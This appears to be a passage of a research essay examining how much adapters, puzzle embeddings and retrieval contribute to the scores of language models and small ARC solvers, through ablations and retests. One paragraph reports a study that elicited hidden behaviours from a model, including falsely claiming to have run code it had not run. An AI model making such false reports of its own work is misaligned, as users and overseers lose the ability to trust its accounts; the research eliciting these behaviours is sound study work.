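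This may well be part of the reason, but the two methods also used different text. Supervised training used solutions from another source, while the other method used the model's own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training might behave differently on the model's own outputs. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions would show how much of the eight-point gap at 13 parameters comes from the reward.

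### Would a better prompt have done the same?

The 76% starting score is doubtful. In another experiment in the same paper, the same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K and reaches 91.8% with 13 parameters, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. That experiment used different training problems and a different prompt format, and took its starting scores from earlier work by other researchers. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists the model at 91.6% without an adapter.

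The same weights score 76%, 88.2% or 91.6% on GSM8K before any adapter training. The scores probably differ because of prompts, sampling settings or the way a grader extracts the final answer. Better prompting and grading would therefore probably provide most, and perhaps all, of the gain that came from training the 13 parameters.

The gains look larger on harder tests. Training 13 parameters raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after full fine-tuning (training all the weights). But the baselines may be too low here as well. On MATH-500, a sample of competition problems, the 13 parameters raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%, while the technical report gives 75.5% for the unadapted model on the MATH benchmark.

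Vergara-Browne and colleagues provide some support for the prompting explanation. Among their shortest programs, prompts mostly scored best, but the researchers compared prompts with ordinary LoRA rather than TinyLoRA.

A retest, *How Low Can You Go* (2026), found that TinyLoRA's success depends heavily on the core. On Qwen2.5-7B, training a few parameters gave much of ordinary LoRA's gain when the score was averaged over four randomly sampled attempts. When the model always picked its most probable next token, it scored higher without the adapter and had less room to improve. The adapter may therefore work partly by making sampled attempts more like the output the model gives when it always picks the most probable token, which a lower sampling temperature could also do.

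Ordinary LoRA at rank 32 raised the GSM8K scores of Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B by about 19 points, so these cores had room to improve, but TinyLoRA barely helped them. Its few random directions may have missed the useful ones. A tiny adapter's failure is therefore much weaker evidence about a core than a success would be.

### Training on rewards that mean nothing

Researchers can also test the core's contribution by removing the information from the training signal instead of shrinking the adapter. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards, although random rewards can't teach a model which answers are right. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models and sometimes made them worse.

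Memorisation is one possible explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Another is that a detail of the training algorithm strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, such as reasoning in computer code. Researchers haven't settled the matter, but under either explanation, the gain comes from the core.

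*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the effect of the core more cleanly. Two checkpoints of OLMo-2, called P1 and P2, received the same LoRA starting weights, stored solutions and random rewards. With one set of solutions, P1 gained 0.6 points and P2 gained 4.5. With the other set, P1 gained 2.9 and P2 gained 13.7. Only the core differed within each pair, so it must account for the difference in gains. The choice of solutions also affected the gains, even though the rewards were random.

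### A random core that can add

An experiment in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) seems to point the other way. Zhong and Andreas gave small two-layer transformers random weights and trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens and their positions into vectors, and the output layer, which turns vectors back into tokens. They froze all the other weights. The columns headed "random" show these networks' scores, and the width is the length of each token's vector.

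| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding a marked item in a list | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

The wide random networks solved all four tasks, including sums that weren't in the training data. Freezing a core therefore shows only that training didn't change it, not that it could already do the task. A random core can still supply useful operations, such as comparing or copying tokens, and the trained layers around it can learn to use them.

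These trained layers are also far too large for the capacity argument to apply. Even the parentheses task, with a vocabulary of four tokens, uses about 70,000 trained parameters at width 1,024. Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random network already contains the algorithm and only needs the right encoding of its inputs and outputs. "Contains" is a loose description, given how badly the narrow networks do. A wide network offers so many random combinations that training can find useful ones.

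Random cores are much worse at storing facts. When Zhong and Andreas tested how well networks of width 128 could memorise arbitrary pairings of numbers, a fully trained network learned 80.5% of them and a random core with trained embeddings learned 4.5%. The fully trained network stored 2.88 bits per trained parameter, and the random core stored 0.41. A frozen random core may therefore be good enough for a simple algorithm but not for a task that needs much knowledge, which fits the 1.1% that random Olmo3 weights scored on GSM8K. Whether it helps has to be tested for each task, since in forecasting a frozen random core did worse than no core.

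### When fine-tuning changes little

Training may add little even when it can change every weight. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models trained this way. In one experiment, a model first learned to count the letter *a* in a string and then, through fine-tuning, the letter *b*. In some of the training data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could count the *a*'s and add one.

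After fine-tuning, the model seemed to have lost the ability to count *a*'s. Jain and colleagues ran three tests to see whether it really had:

- **Pruning.** They deleted the neurons that most interfered with the old task. Removing only 5 to 15 of them restored much of the model's ability to count *a*'s and damaged its new ability to count *b*'s. This worked when fine-tuning had used a small learning rate.
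- **Probing.** They trained a simple linear readout on each layer's output. It could usually still recover the number of *a*'s, so the network was computing the old answer without reporting it.
- **Retraining.** They trained the model on the old task again. When it had seen many *b* tasks in pretraining, it recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. When it had seen few, recovery took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had never specialised in counting *a*'s.

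They also trained models to write children's stories and then to avoid plot twists. One of these models and a control that had never seen twists were then trained to write them. Both models included twists in 12% of their stories before this training. After 30 steps, the first model included them in 56% and the control in 31%. By 3,000 steps, the figures were 75% and 81%, so the earlier training gave a head start that later disappeared.

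Jain and colleagues use "wrapper" for the thin change inside the network's weights, while other sources use it for the program outside the network, also called a harness. Jain and colleagues' evidence comes from small models, often with a deliberate shortcut in the data. With a higher learning rate and no shortcut, fine-tuning did alter the underlying computation, so a thin change is common in these experiments but not inevitable. An adapter's size limits how much it can add but doesn't show how much it did add.

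### Where LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning

If adapters have limited capacity, they should do worse than full fine-tuning when there is a lot to learn. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested this with ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models. On small and medium-sized datasets for instruction-following and reasoning, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning. With more data, low-rank adapters began to learn more slowly, at a point that depended on their rank. They kept improving without hitting a fixed limit, but each further improvement took more training.

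In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines explains this by comparing the amount of information in the rewards with the size of the adapter. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provides at most 320,000 bits of reward, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3 million parameters. The test used Llama because Qwen's pretraining on mathematical data would have made it harder to see what the model had learned from reinforcement learning.

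Capacity is only part of the explanation. Adapters on only the attention layers did worse than similarly sized adapters on the feed-forward layers. At every rank, LoRA also handled large training batches less well.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters. *Bits That Count* measures the generalisable information a model absorbs in training and finds that eliciting an existing capability requires orders of magnitude less of this information than teaching a new one. The measure also predicts when LoRA will fall behind full fine-tuning.

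### A test with three cores

To find out what an adapter contributes, testers could train the same kind of adapter on the pretrained core, on a core with the same architecture and random weights, and on a smaller pretrained core from the same family. The adapters should be the same size in bits, which means that a LoRA needs a higher rank on a narrower core. Each pairing of adapter and core needs its own training run and learning rate.

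Adapter sizes should range from a few dozen bits to full fine-tuning, because testing a single size can mislead. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained the model on examples of each behaviour. With only 5% of the LoRA parameters trainable, it reached 64% of its full-adapter score for false claims of running code and 0% for the other two behaviours. Very small fractions taught it none of the behaviours and the full adapter taught it all three, so only intermediate sizes separated the existing behaviour from the new ones.

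When the core is random, testers should train the adapter on worked solutions. Reinforcement learning can't start if the core never earns a reward, so failure under that method wouldn't measure the adapter's capacity. Testers should also give the unadapted core a well-tuned prompt and score it with the same grader. To rule out memorised answers, they should use questions written after the core's training data ends.

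| Result | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| A tuned prompt matches the adapter | The adapter mostly changes format or habits |
| A tiny adapter works on the pretrained core but not on the random one | The core acquired most of the skill in pretraining |
| The adapter works equally well on both | The task doesn't need pretraining |
| The score climbs steadily as the adapter grows to many megabytes | The adapter is probably storing new material |
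| The smaller core needs a larger adapter for the same score | The adapter is making up for something the smaller core lacks |

Morris and colleagues' results are weak evidence for the last pattern. Across their six benchmarks, training 13 parameters on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, while training 16 parameters on the 3-billion-parameter model recovered only 29%. Both figures depend on the doubtful baselines, so the comparison would need to be repeated with tuned prompts. The same controls would also be useful for the very small puzzle solvers that learn a separate embedding for each puzzle.

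## What produced the scores of very small models on the ARC puzzles?

In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters and no pretraining on text. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported that it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles older and easier than ARC-AGI-2, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. They credited HRM's brain-inspired design. Other researchers have since tested nearly every part of HRM and its successors, and the brain-inspired part seems to contribute little to the ARC score.

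Each ARC-AGI-1 task has two or three demonstrations (solved pairs of grids) and one or two test inputs. A solver has two attempts at each test input and must get every cell right. ARC Prize publishes 400 training tasks and 400 evaluation tasks, and keeps another 100 offline to check claims.

### How HRM learns a puzzle

HRM receives a puzzle's demonstrations only as training examples, whereas a language model would get them in its prompt with the test input and have to work out the rule, such as "colour the largest shape red". HRM's developers turn each demonstration into a separate training example, including those from the evaluation tasks, and withhold only the evaluation tasks' test outputs. The network receives each input grid with a puzzle embedding, a learned vector that identifies the task. Training adjusts this vector and the weights shared across tasks until the network turns the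 demonstration inputs into the right outputs. The network then receives the test input with the same task's identifier.

Three demonstrations give the network little to learn from, so the developers make about 1,000 augmented copies of each task by rotating, flipping and shifting the grids and swapping colours. Each copy has its own embedding. At test time the network solves all the copies, a program reverses the changes in its answers, and the two most common answers become the two attempts.

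The network has two coupled modules, both small transformers. The fast module updates its state twice, the slow module then updates once, and the pair repeats this cycle. An outer refinement loop runs the whole network again from the state it has reached, up to 16 times. During training, the network gets a correction after every pass through this loop and learns to estimate when to stop.

### Testing HRM part by part

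ARC Prize first ran HRM on its hidden tasks, and HRM scored 32%, lower than on the public tasks. The drop is weak evidence that HRM had overfitted the public tasks, because ARC Prize had not matched the two sets for difficulty, and with 100 hidden tasks the 95% interval is about 9 points either way. HRM scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

Wang and colleagues compared HRM with an ordinary transformer that scored 21%, but their baseline also lacked the refinement loop, so the comparison couldn't show whether HRM's architecture or the loop mattered. The ablations in ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025, separated the two. An ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters, placed in the same pipeline, came within about 5 points of HRM without any tuning. With a single pass through the outer loop, the transformer and HRM scored the same. HRM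 used more compute than the transformer, which may explain part of the roughly 5-point gap.

The refinement loop made a much larger difference. Adding one refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from using more passes in training, and additional passes at test time helped much less. A model trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one at test time scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

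A post-hoc ablation would therefore have understated the loop's contribution, because removing the loop from the finished model lowers the score only a little, while training without it cuts the score by about half. In He and Wu's small networks, post-hoc ablation had the opposite effect and exaggerated the losses.

ARC Prize also changed the training data. HRM had trained on 960 tasks: the 400 training tasks, 160 from a related collection called ConceptARC, and the demonstrations of the 400 evaluation tasks. When trained only on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations, it scored 31% instead of 41%. Training with 300 augmented copies per task worked nearly as well as with 1,000, and 30 copies came within 4% of the best result.

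ARC Prize concluded that most of the performance comes from memorising solutions to the evaluation tasks, although the test answers had not leaked into training. The network learns each puzzle's rule from its demonstrations before the test, then applies the rule to a new grid. ARC Prize compared this approach to an earlier system by Liao and Gu, which trains from scratch on one puzzle at a time and scores 21%. It guessed that HRM would score about the same if trained that way, but did not have time to run the experiment.

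### The Tiny Recursive Model

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) interpreted ARC Prize's results as showing that the recursion inside HRM added little, and tried to make the recursion more effective. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces HRM's two modules with one two-layer network of 7 million parameters. The network repeatedly updates a working state, then uses it to revise its current answer. TRM kept the augmentation, puzzle embeddings and vote, and scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1.

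Jolicoeur-Martineau's own ablations used difficult Sudokus. Sending the training signal back through a full round of recursion, instead of only its last step, raised accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%. But Sudoku results are a poor guide to ARC results. Replacing the attention layers with simpler layers raised the Sudoku score from 74.7% to 87.4% but lowered the ARC-AGI-1 score from 44.6% to 29.6%.

ARC Prize trained TRM with the published code and released the resulting checkpoint. In December 2025, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested this checkpoint on the 400 public evaluation tasks without retraining it. They scored only the top answer:

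| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Vote over 1,000 augmented copies | 40.00% |
| One pass on the original puzzle | 29.25% |
| Answer after the first recursion step, with the vote | 38.25% |
| Blank puzzle identifier, with the vote | 0% |
| Random puzzle identifiers, with the vote | 0% |

The vote accounts for 10.75 points, more than a quarter of the score. ARC Prize had found that using a smaller pool of votes lowered HRM's score only slightly, but it had not removed the vote entirely. A modest number of votes would explain both results if it provides most of the benefit. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, likewise found little difference between 256 and 512 copies on ARC-AGI-2.

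The result for the first recursion step is harder to interpret. The final score in that experiment was 40.50%, so later steps added only about two points. Roye-Azar and colleagues describe the checkpoint as having four recursive cycles, which matches the four updates of the working state in ARC Prize's configuration. But the configuration also repeats those updates and the answer revision three times per pass, and TRM makes up to 16 passes. Their description does not make clear how much of this outer repetition was still running at "step one". The result therefore shows that extra steps of the kind they varied add little, but it does not show that one application of the network is enough.

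In the same configuration, each pass through the outer loop runs the two-layer network 3 × (4 + 1) = 15 times. With 16 passes and 1,000 copies, one test input can require 240,000 runs of the network.

### What the zero means

Without the right identifier, the network has no information about which rule to apply. Its input doesn't include the demonstrations, and the same test grid could call for a rotation, a change of colour or something else. A person given only that grid would also fail. Random identifiers are even less helpful because they point to other puzzles' embeddings. A score of zero therefore shows that the finished system depends on the embedding, but not where the skill is stored.

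The embedding might contain the rule itself, with the network acting as a general interpreter that carries it out, or it might be little more than a label that selects a rule stored in the shared weights. Removing the embedding would reduce the score to zero in either case. Roye-Azar and colleagues hypothesize that the embedding works as a key for retrieving a task-specific program.

Researchers can separate these possibilities by freezing the shared weights and training only new embeddings for new puzzles. McGovern tried this on ARC-AGI-2 demonstrations with a TRM already trained on ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Training the embeddings alone gave a score near zero, while training all the weights worked much better. That network was evidently not a general interpreter, although the new puzzles were harder and the training was short.

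Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (*Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, 2026) report that their later system, CHARM, can adapt to an unseen puzzle by training only 512 numbers while the shared weights stay frozen. CHARM organises its embeddings differently and can train on many more examples. How much the embedding and the network each contribute probably depends on the system's design and training.

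An informal test of HRM is weak evidence that the shared weights can also store puzzle-specific information. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *The Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, set all the embeddings to zero in the checkpoint trained for ARC-AGI-2. The altered checkpoint scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2 but 41% on ARC-AGI-1. The most likely explanation is that many of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, with their answers, were in its training data, so the network could recognise the grids without an identifier. If so, the 41% measures recall of training examples and is little evidence of an ability to solve new puzzles.

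### The table left out of the parameter count

The embedding table is much larger than either network. ARC Prize's published commands for building the ARC-AGI-1 dataset combine 960 tasks with up to 1,000 augmented copies of each. Counting the originals, that allows about 961,000 embeddings of 512 numbers, or 492 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues measured about 876,000 embeddings, perhaps because some copies were duplicates:

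876,000 × 512 ≈ 448 million parameters

| Model | Advertised parameters | Embedding table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 448 million | 475 million |
| TRM | 7 million | 448 million | 455 million |

TRM's table has 64 times as many parameters as its network. Jolicoeur-Martineau says that TRM beats most large language models with less than 0.01% of their parameters. One of the models compared is DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Even with the table included, TRM has only about 0.07% as many parameters as R1.

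The designers disclosed the embeddings, and there is a case for listing them separately, because the network uses only one per prediction and it serves partly the same purpose as a language model's prompt. But the capacity argument about adapters doesn't apply here, because an embedding is large enough to hold a whole answer. At 16 bits per number, one embedding holds 8,192 bits, while a complete 30 × 30 grid in ten colours needs only about 3,000. The reason to think an embedding doesn't contain an answer is that the test answers were absent from training.

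Zhao and colleagues tested how much of this capacity the system needs. Shortening each embedding from 512 numbers to 8 lowered the score from about 50% to 38% in a short training run. They then replaced the separate embeddings with one vector per puzzle, combined with shared vectors for rotations, flips and colour changes. In a longer run with extra training examples, the resulting table, with 1.5 million parameters, scored 79.25%, while the full table, with 448.9 million, averaged 78.50%.

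So the system fails completely without the right puzzle identifier, but most of the table is redundant. Removing more than 99% of the table's parameters causes no visible loss of accuracy. The 79.25% comes from a single run, though, and the small table did slightly worse when a puzzle counted as solved if the right answer appeared anywhere in the top 1,000. With less training, the full table solved 19 puzzles that none of the purely shared designs could.

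### Optimisation and more examples

*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compares several recursive designs under similar conditions. The comparison also includes a non-recursive transformer and the paper's own recursive model, which has 13.6 million parameters. The ARC scores below allow two attempts.

| Test | Non-recursive | HRM | TRM | Their model |
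|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 33.5% | 40.3% | 44.6% | 59.5% |
| Sudoku | 18.3% | 50.0% | 87.4% | 98.4% |
| Mazes | 8.0% | 71.1% | 80.0% | 84.7% |

Recursion makes an enormous difference on Sudoku and mazes but a modest one on ARC. The exact gaps on ARC may be unreliable. Shakhvalieva and colleagues say they retrained the older models, but the HRM and TRM scores match the published ones to the decimal, which would be surprising for new training runs.

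At equal parameter counts, one shared module did better than separate fast and slow modules on ARC-AGI-1. The largest improvements came from optimisation: choosing how far back through the recursion to send the training signal, using large batches, and limiting how much the state can change at each step. But these choices were tested one at a time only on arithmetic, Sudoku and a cellular automaton, so it isn't clear which of them produced the 15-point lead over TRM on ARC. Running more refinement steps than in training helped on Sudoku and arithmetic but added little on ARC. Wang and colleagues had noticed the same thing about HRM and suggested that ARC solutions need only a few transformations.

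More training examples had a larger effect than a better embedding table in CHARM. Zhao and colleagues used programs that generate new examples of the training tasks, and crossed this change with their restructured table, which here combined the shared vectors with a short separate one for each copy:

| Test | Extra examples | Full table | Restructured table |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | No | 60.0% | 64.9% |
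| ARC-AGI-1 | Yes | 78.5% | 80.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | No | 15.4% | 18.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Yes | 28.2% | 37.2% |

The extra examples came only from the training tasks, yet they added 16 to 19 points on ARC-AGI-1. Practice on other puzzles can therefore help a great deal, which qualifies ARC Prize's conclusion that transfer between tasks is limited. HRM may have had too few examples of each training task to benefit more. With longer training, CHARM reached 84.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 46.7% on ARC-AGI-2. Its ARC-AGI-1 version has about 44 million parameters, including the table.

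Recursion isn't necessary for a score like TRM's, either. N8python's *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* describes a 50-million-parameter transformer that solved 9.0% of the public evaluation tasks with one direct answer. It reached 47.75% after further training on the test puzzles' demonstrations, with 128 augmented candidates and two attempts. These changes were made together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

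### What the networks compute

Wang and colleagues thought, from HRM's intermediate answers, that the model searched and backtracked on Sudoku but improved its ARC grids step by step. Sawtell-Rickson considered the Sudoku example very weak evidence of backtracking. Many procedures could produce a sequence of improving grids.

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) intervened on the internal states of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). The slow module's state carried most of the developing solution on Sudoku, while the fast module's state carried more of the intermediate path in mazes. These results don't fit a fixed division in which one module plans and the other carries out the plan. A recurrent transformer with only one state also did slightly better than HRM at solving whole Sudokus.

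Rodrigues and Kang could read information about the puzzles' constraints from the network's states with about 90% accuracy. But deleting the directions that carried this information did no more damage than deleting random ones, so the network may not have relied on them. They didn't run the state interventions on ARC because its tasks vary too much for the results to be interpretable.

Findings from Sudoku may not carry over to ARC. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, a critique with the same main title as the original paper, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) raised HRM's Sudoku score from about 55% to over 90% by letting the model stop when it classified an answer as complete. But McGovern found that TRM's stopping signal didn't reliably identify correct answers on unseen ARC-AGI-2 test inputs.

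The hidden-task score is good evidence that HRM can learn a rule from demonstrations and apply it to a new grid. It doesn't show that HRM can work out an unfamiliar rule without further training, which is what people often mean by reasoning on ARC. A direct test would put the demonstrations in the input and remove the puzzle embedding. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that they had tried this in earlier versions. They said the approach worked well on larger ARC-like datasets, but embeddings did significantly better on ARC itself, where examples are scarce. ARC Prize did not repeat the comparison.

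## What does the network know once retrieval is switched off?

The small ARC solvers scored zero without their puzzle embeddings. Removing retrieval from a language model is usually less drastic, because the model learned many facts in training and can still answer some questions from its weights. Testers can therefore compare its scores with and without documents, which seems to separate the facts stored in the core from those the system looks up. Some researchers hope to go further and move nearly all facts out of the core.

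### One set of questions, five conditions

Suppose testers put the same 100 factual questions to a model in five ways, with these invented results:

| What the model receives | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The question only (closed-book) | 40 |
| The question and whatever its retriever finds (open-book) | 65 |
| The question and a passage containing the answer | 88 |
| The question and a passage on another subject | 35 |
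| The question and a passage altered to give a wrong answer | 20 |

The closed-book score is a lower bound on stored knowledge, because a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. The 23-point gap between the open-book score and the score with the correct passage is due to the retriever, since a perfect one would close it. The 12 questions that the model misses even with the correct passage are reading failures, apart from any questions that are faulty.

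The 88% score overstates how well the network reads, because the network could answer 40 of the 100 questions without reading anything. If it still gets all 40 right with the passage, the passage helped with 48 of the other 60, or 80%. Testers can rule out memory altogether by using passages about invented people.

The irrelevant passage lowers the score by 5 points, which measures distraction. The altered passage lowers it by 20, so the model dropped at least 20 answers that it had right without help. Testers should also count how often the model repeats the passage's wrong answer, which measures reliance on context directly. A high count can be good if the model needs to follow a document such as a shop's refund policy that changed yesterday, but it is bad if a user's search returned a spam page. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) trained Qwen models to query a database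 of facts while writing. They report that the models followed the database even when it contradicted their weights.

### The cognitive core

Some researchers want a low closed-book score. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he would like to strip out most of a model's memory and keep only "the algorithms for thought", which he calls the cognitive core. This core would look up most facts and detect when a lookup was needed. He guessed that a billion parameters might be enough, compared with about a trillion in the leading models of the time.

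Karpathy argues that most internet text is rubbish, so models have to be huge to compress it, and most of that compression is memorising. He also thinks memory gets in the way, because a model can often get by on recall, while people are bad at memorising and so have to find general patterns. But he concedes that the core needs some basic knowledge, because nobody can think properly while looking everything up.

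Facts probably need space in the model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the example of an organisation's founding year. If it could be any year from about 1500 to 2025, storing it takes about 9 bits, and nothing else the model knows will reduce that. Crespin and colleagues cite an estimate that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a billion-parameter core could hold at most 250 MB of facts. A method such as long division, by contrast, takes up the same space however many sums there are to do.

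The objection is that models may need the facts to learn the methods. In a 2024 post that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Karpathy wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in training data. He expected models to get larger before they got smaller, because it would take large models to rewrite the data in a cleaner form. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Goedecke adds that people learn a technique from concrete examples, and a model that loses the examples may lose the technique too. He also says that larger models seem to form broader concepts. A question about dogs activates patterns for "animal" and "pet" in a large model, but only "dog" in a small one. If good reasoning depends on concepts like these, a small core would reason worse even with a perfect search engine.

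A June 2026 model with 3 billion parameters gives Karpathy some support. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) reports that it performed about as well as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, two leading models of late 2025, on contest mathematics and programming. The paper proposes that reasoning with checkable answers compresses into few parameters, while general knowledge needs many. But at 2 bits per parameter, the model still has room for 750 MB of facts, including many theorems and standard tricks. The result therefore shows that a small model can reason well, but not whether it could do so without those facts.

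### Training a core to look facts up

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep facts out of the weights from the start. Later work calls their design a Limited Memory Language Model (LMLM). They used a language model to mark specific facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, such as the date in "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769". They stored these facts in a database of 54.6 million entries, each with an entity, a relation and a value. In the training text, they inserted a lookup for Napoleon's birth date just before the date itself.

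Ordinary training penalises the network for every token it fails to predict. Zhao and colleagues masked the looked-up values, which means they left them out of the penalty:

loss = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens), summed over every position *t* that is not in *M*

Here *M* is the set of positions that hold values from the database. Training penalizes the network for failing to request Napoleon's birth date, but not for failing to predict the date itself. The network still receives the date as input and can use it to predict the rest of the sentence. However, it can learn any fact that the marking missed.

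*CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same group, changes how the lookup works. The network uses the vector it has computed at the point of lookup as its query, instead of writing the query in words, and the database returns a short piece of text. The Wikipedia version of this database has about 240 million entries.

Both groups of experiments include a run with the database off. For CO-LMLM, Feldman and colleagues did this by blocking the special token that starts a lookup. They also include an ordinary model with the same architecture, trained on the same text without lookups. This is in effect a retrained ablation, so the table shows both kinds of ablation for one system:

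| System and test | Database on | Database off | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM, FactScore | 31.9 | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| LMLM, T-REx | 58.1 | 38.5 | 52.0 |
| CO-LMLM, FactScore | 34.2 | 18.7 | 10.0 |
| CO-LMLM, T-REx | 47.4 | 27.4 | 46.3 |
| CO-LMLM, TriviaQA | 31.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| CO-LMLM, PopQA | 46.5 | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| CO-LMLM, SimpleQA | 21.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The LMLM has 382 million parameters and the CO-LMLM 360 million. FactScore is the percentage of claims in a generated biography that a trusted source supports. In T-REx the model fills in a missing word, and the last three tests ask short factual questions.

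On the short questions, the core without its database does about as well as the ordinary model. That is weak evidence that the facts have left the weights, because an ordinary model of this size gets few of the answers right anyway. T-REx is more informative. The ordinary model gets 46.3% right on it and the CO-LMLM core only 27.4%, so the mask evidently did keep knowledge out of the weights. Some of the core's remaining correct answers may be guesses. For example, one item describes a man born in 1968 as "an Indian" followed by a blank, and a model could fill in "actor" without having learned anything about him.

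The two kinds of ablation also give very different results on T-REx. Switching the database off lowers CO-LMLM's score by 20 points, but a model that never had a database scores only 1.1 points less than the full system.

Surprisingly, CO-LMLM's core scores higher on FactScore without its database than the ordinary model does, but this doesn't necessarily mean it knows more. FactScore measures the share of claims that are correct, so a model that has learned to leave dates and names to a database might write vaguer biographies with fewer mistakes.

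A version of CO-LMLM trained on general web text scored 21.7% on SimpleQA with its database on and 0.5% with it off. The higher score is about level with GPT-4o mini's and above Claude Sonnet 4.5's on the public leaderboard, but SimpleQA is meant to measure knowledge in the weights, and those models answered without retrieval.

Feldman and colleagues also found that most open-book errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry, and fewer from not looking anything up. Forcing the model to make a lookup before answering raised scores by up to 9.3 points. The model rarely misused a fact once it had the right one, so reading skill was not the bottleneck, at least when the retrieved text is only a few words long.

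Neither system's scores fell on standard tests of language understanding. This is good evidence that moving specific facts out of a small model need not harm its grasp of language. It is much weaker evidence about Karpathy's core, because models with fewer than 400 million parameters do little multi-step reasoning with or without a database.

Crespin and colleagues prepared their models for a missing database by making 10% of lookups fail during fine-tuning, so that the models learned to continue using only their own weights. They then emptied the database and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that could come next (lower is better). On general-knowledge text, average perplexity rose from 5.89 to 7.40. Models fine-tuned on the same text without lookups averaged 7.03. This small difference may not reflect any missing knowledge, because writing queries that return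 nothing also raises the first figure. The models had also gone through ordinary pretraining, so the facts were already in their weights.

### Engram: a lookup memory inside the network

DeepSeek's Engram, published in January 2026, puts the store inside the model. It resembles the n-gram caches of Parameter Golf, except that its table holds trained vectors instead of counts. At each position, a hash function turns the last two tokens, and separately the last three, into row numbers, and the model fetches those rows. It then scales the result by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the network's current state. The main model does this at layers 2 and 15 of 30, and the table holds 5.7 billion of its 26.7 billion parameters.

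Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, suppressed only the table's output in the finished model. The model kept just 29% to 44% of its original scores on factual tests, with the lowest share on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. It kept 81% to 93% on reading comprehension tests, which supply the passage. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

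They also warn that this post-hoc test creates a mismatch between training and use, which may add noise to tasks that mix several abilities, so they discuss only factual recall and reading, where the signal is clearest. The test is least reliable for mathematics and general reasoning, the abilities that matter most for a cognitive core.

The same paper also compares the Engram model with one trained without a table. The comparison model has more expert sub-networks instead, which bring it to the same total size. It uses the same number of parameters per token and was trained on the same text. It scored 48.8% on TriviaQA, and the Engram model scored 50.7%. This gap of 1.9 points is much smaller than the drop of about 36 points from suppressing the table, so a network trained without the table evidently stores most of the same trivia somewhere else. On C3, a Chinese reading test, the two methods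 show similar losses, about 4.5 points from suppressing the table and 3.5 from training without it.

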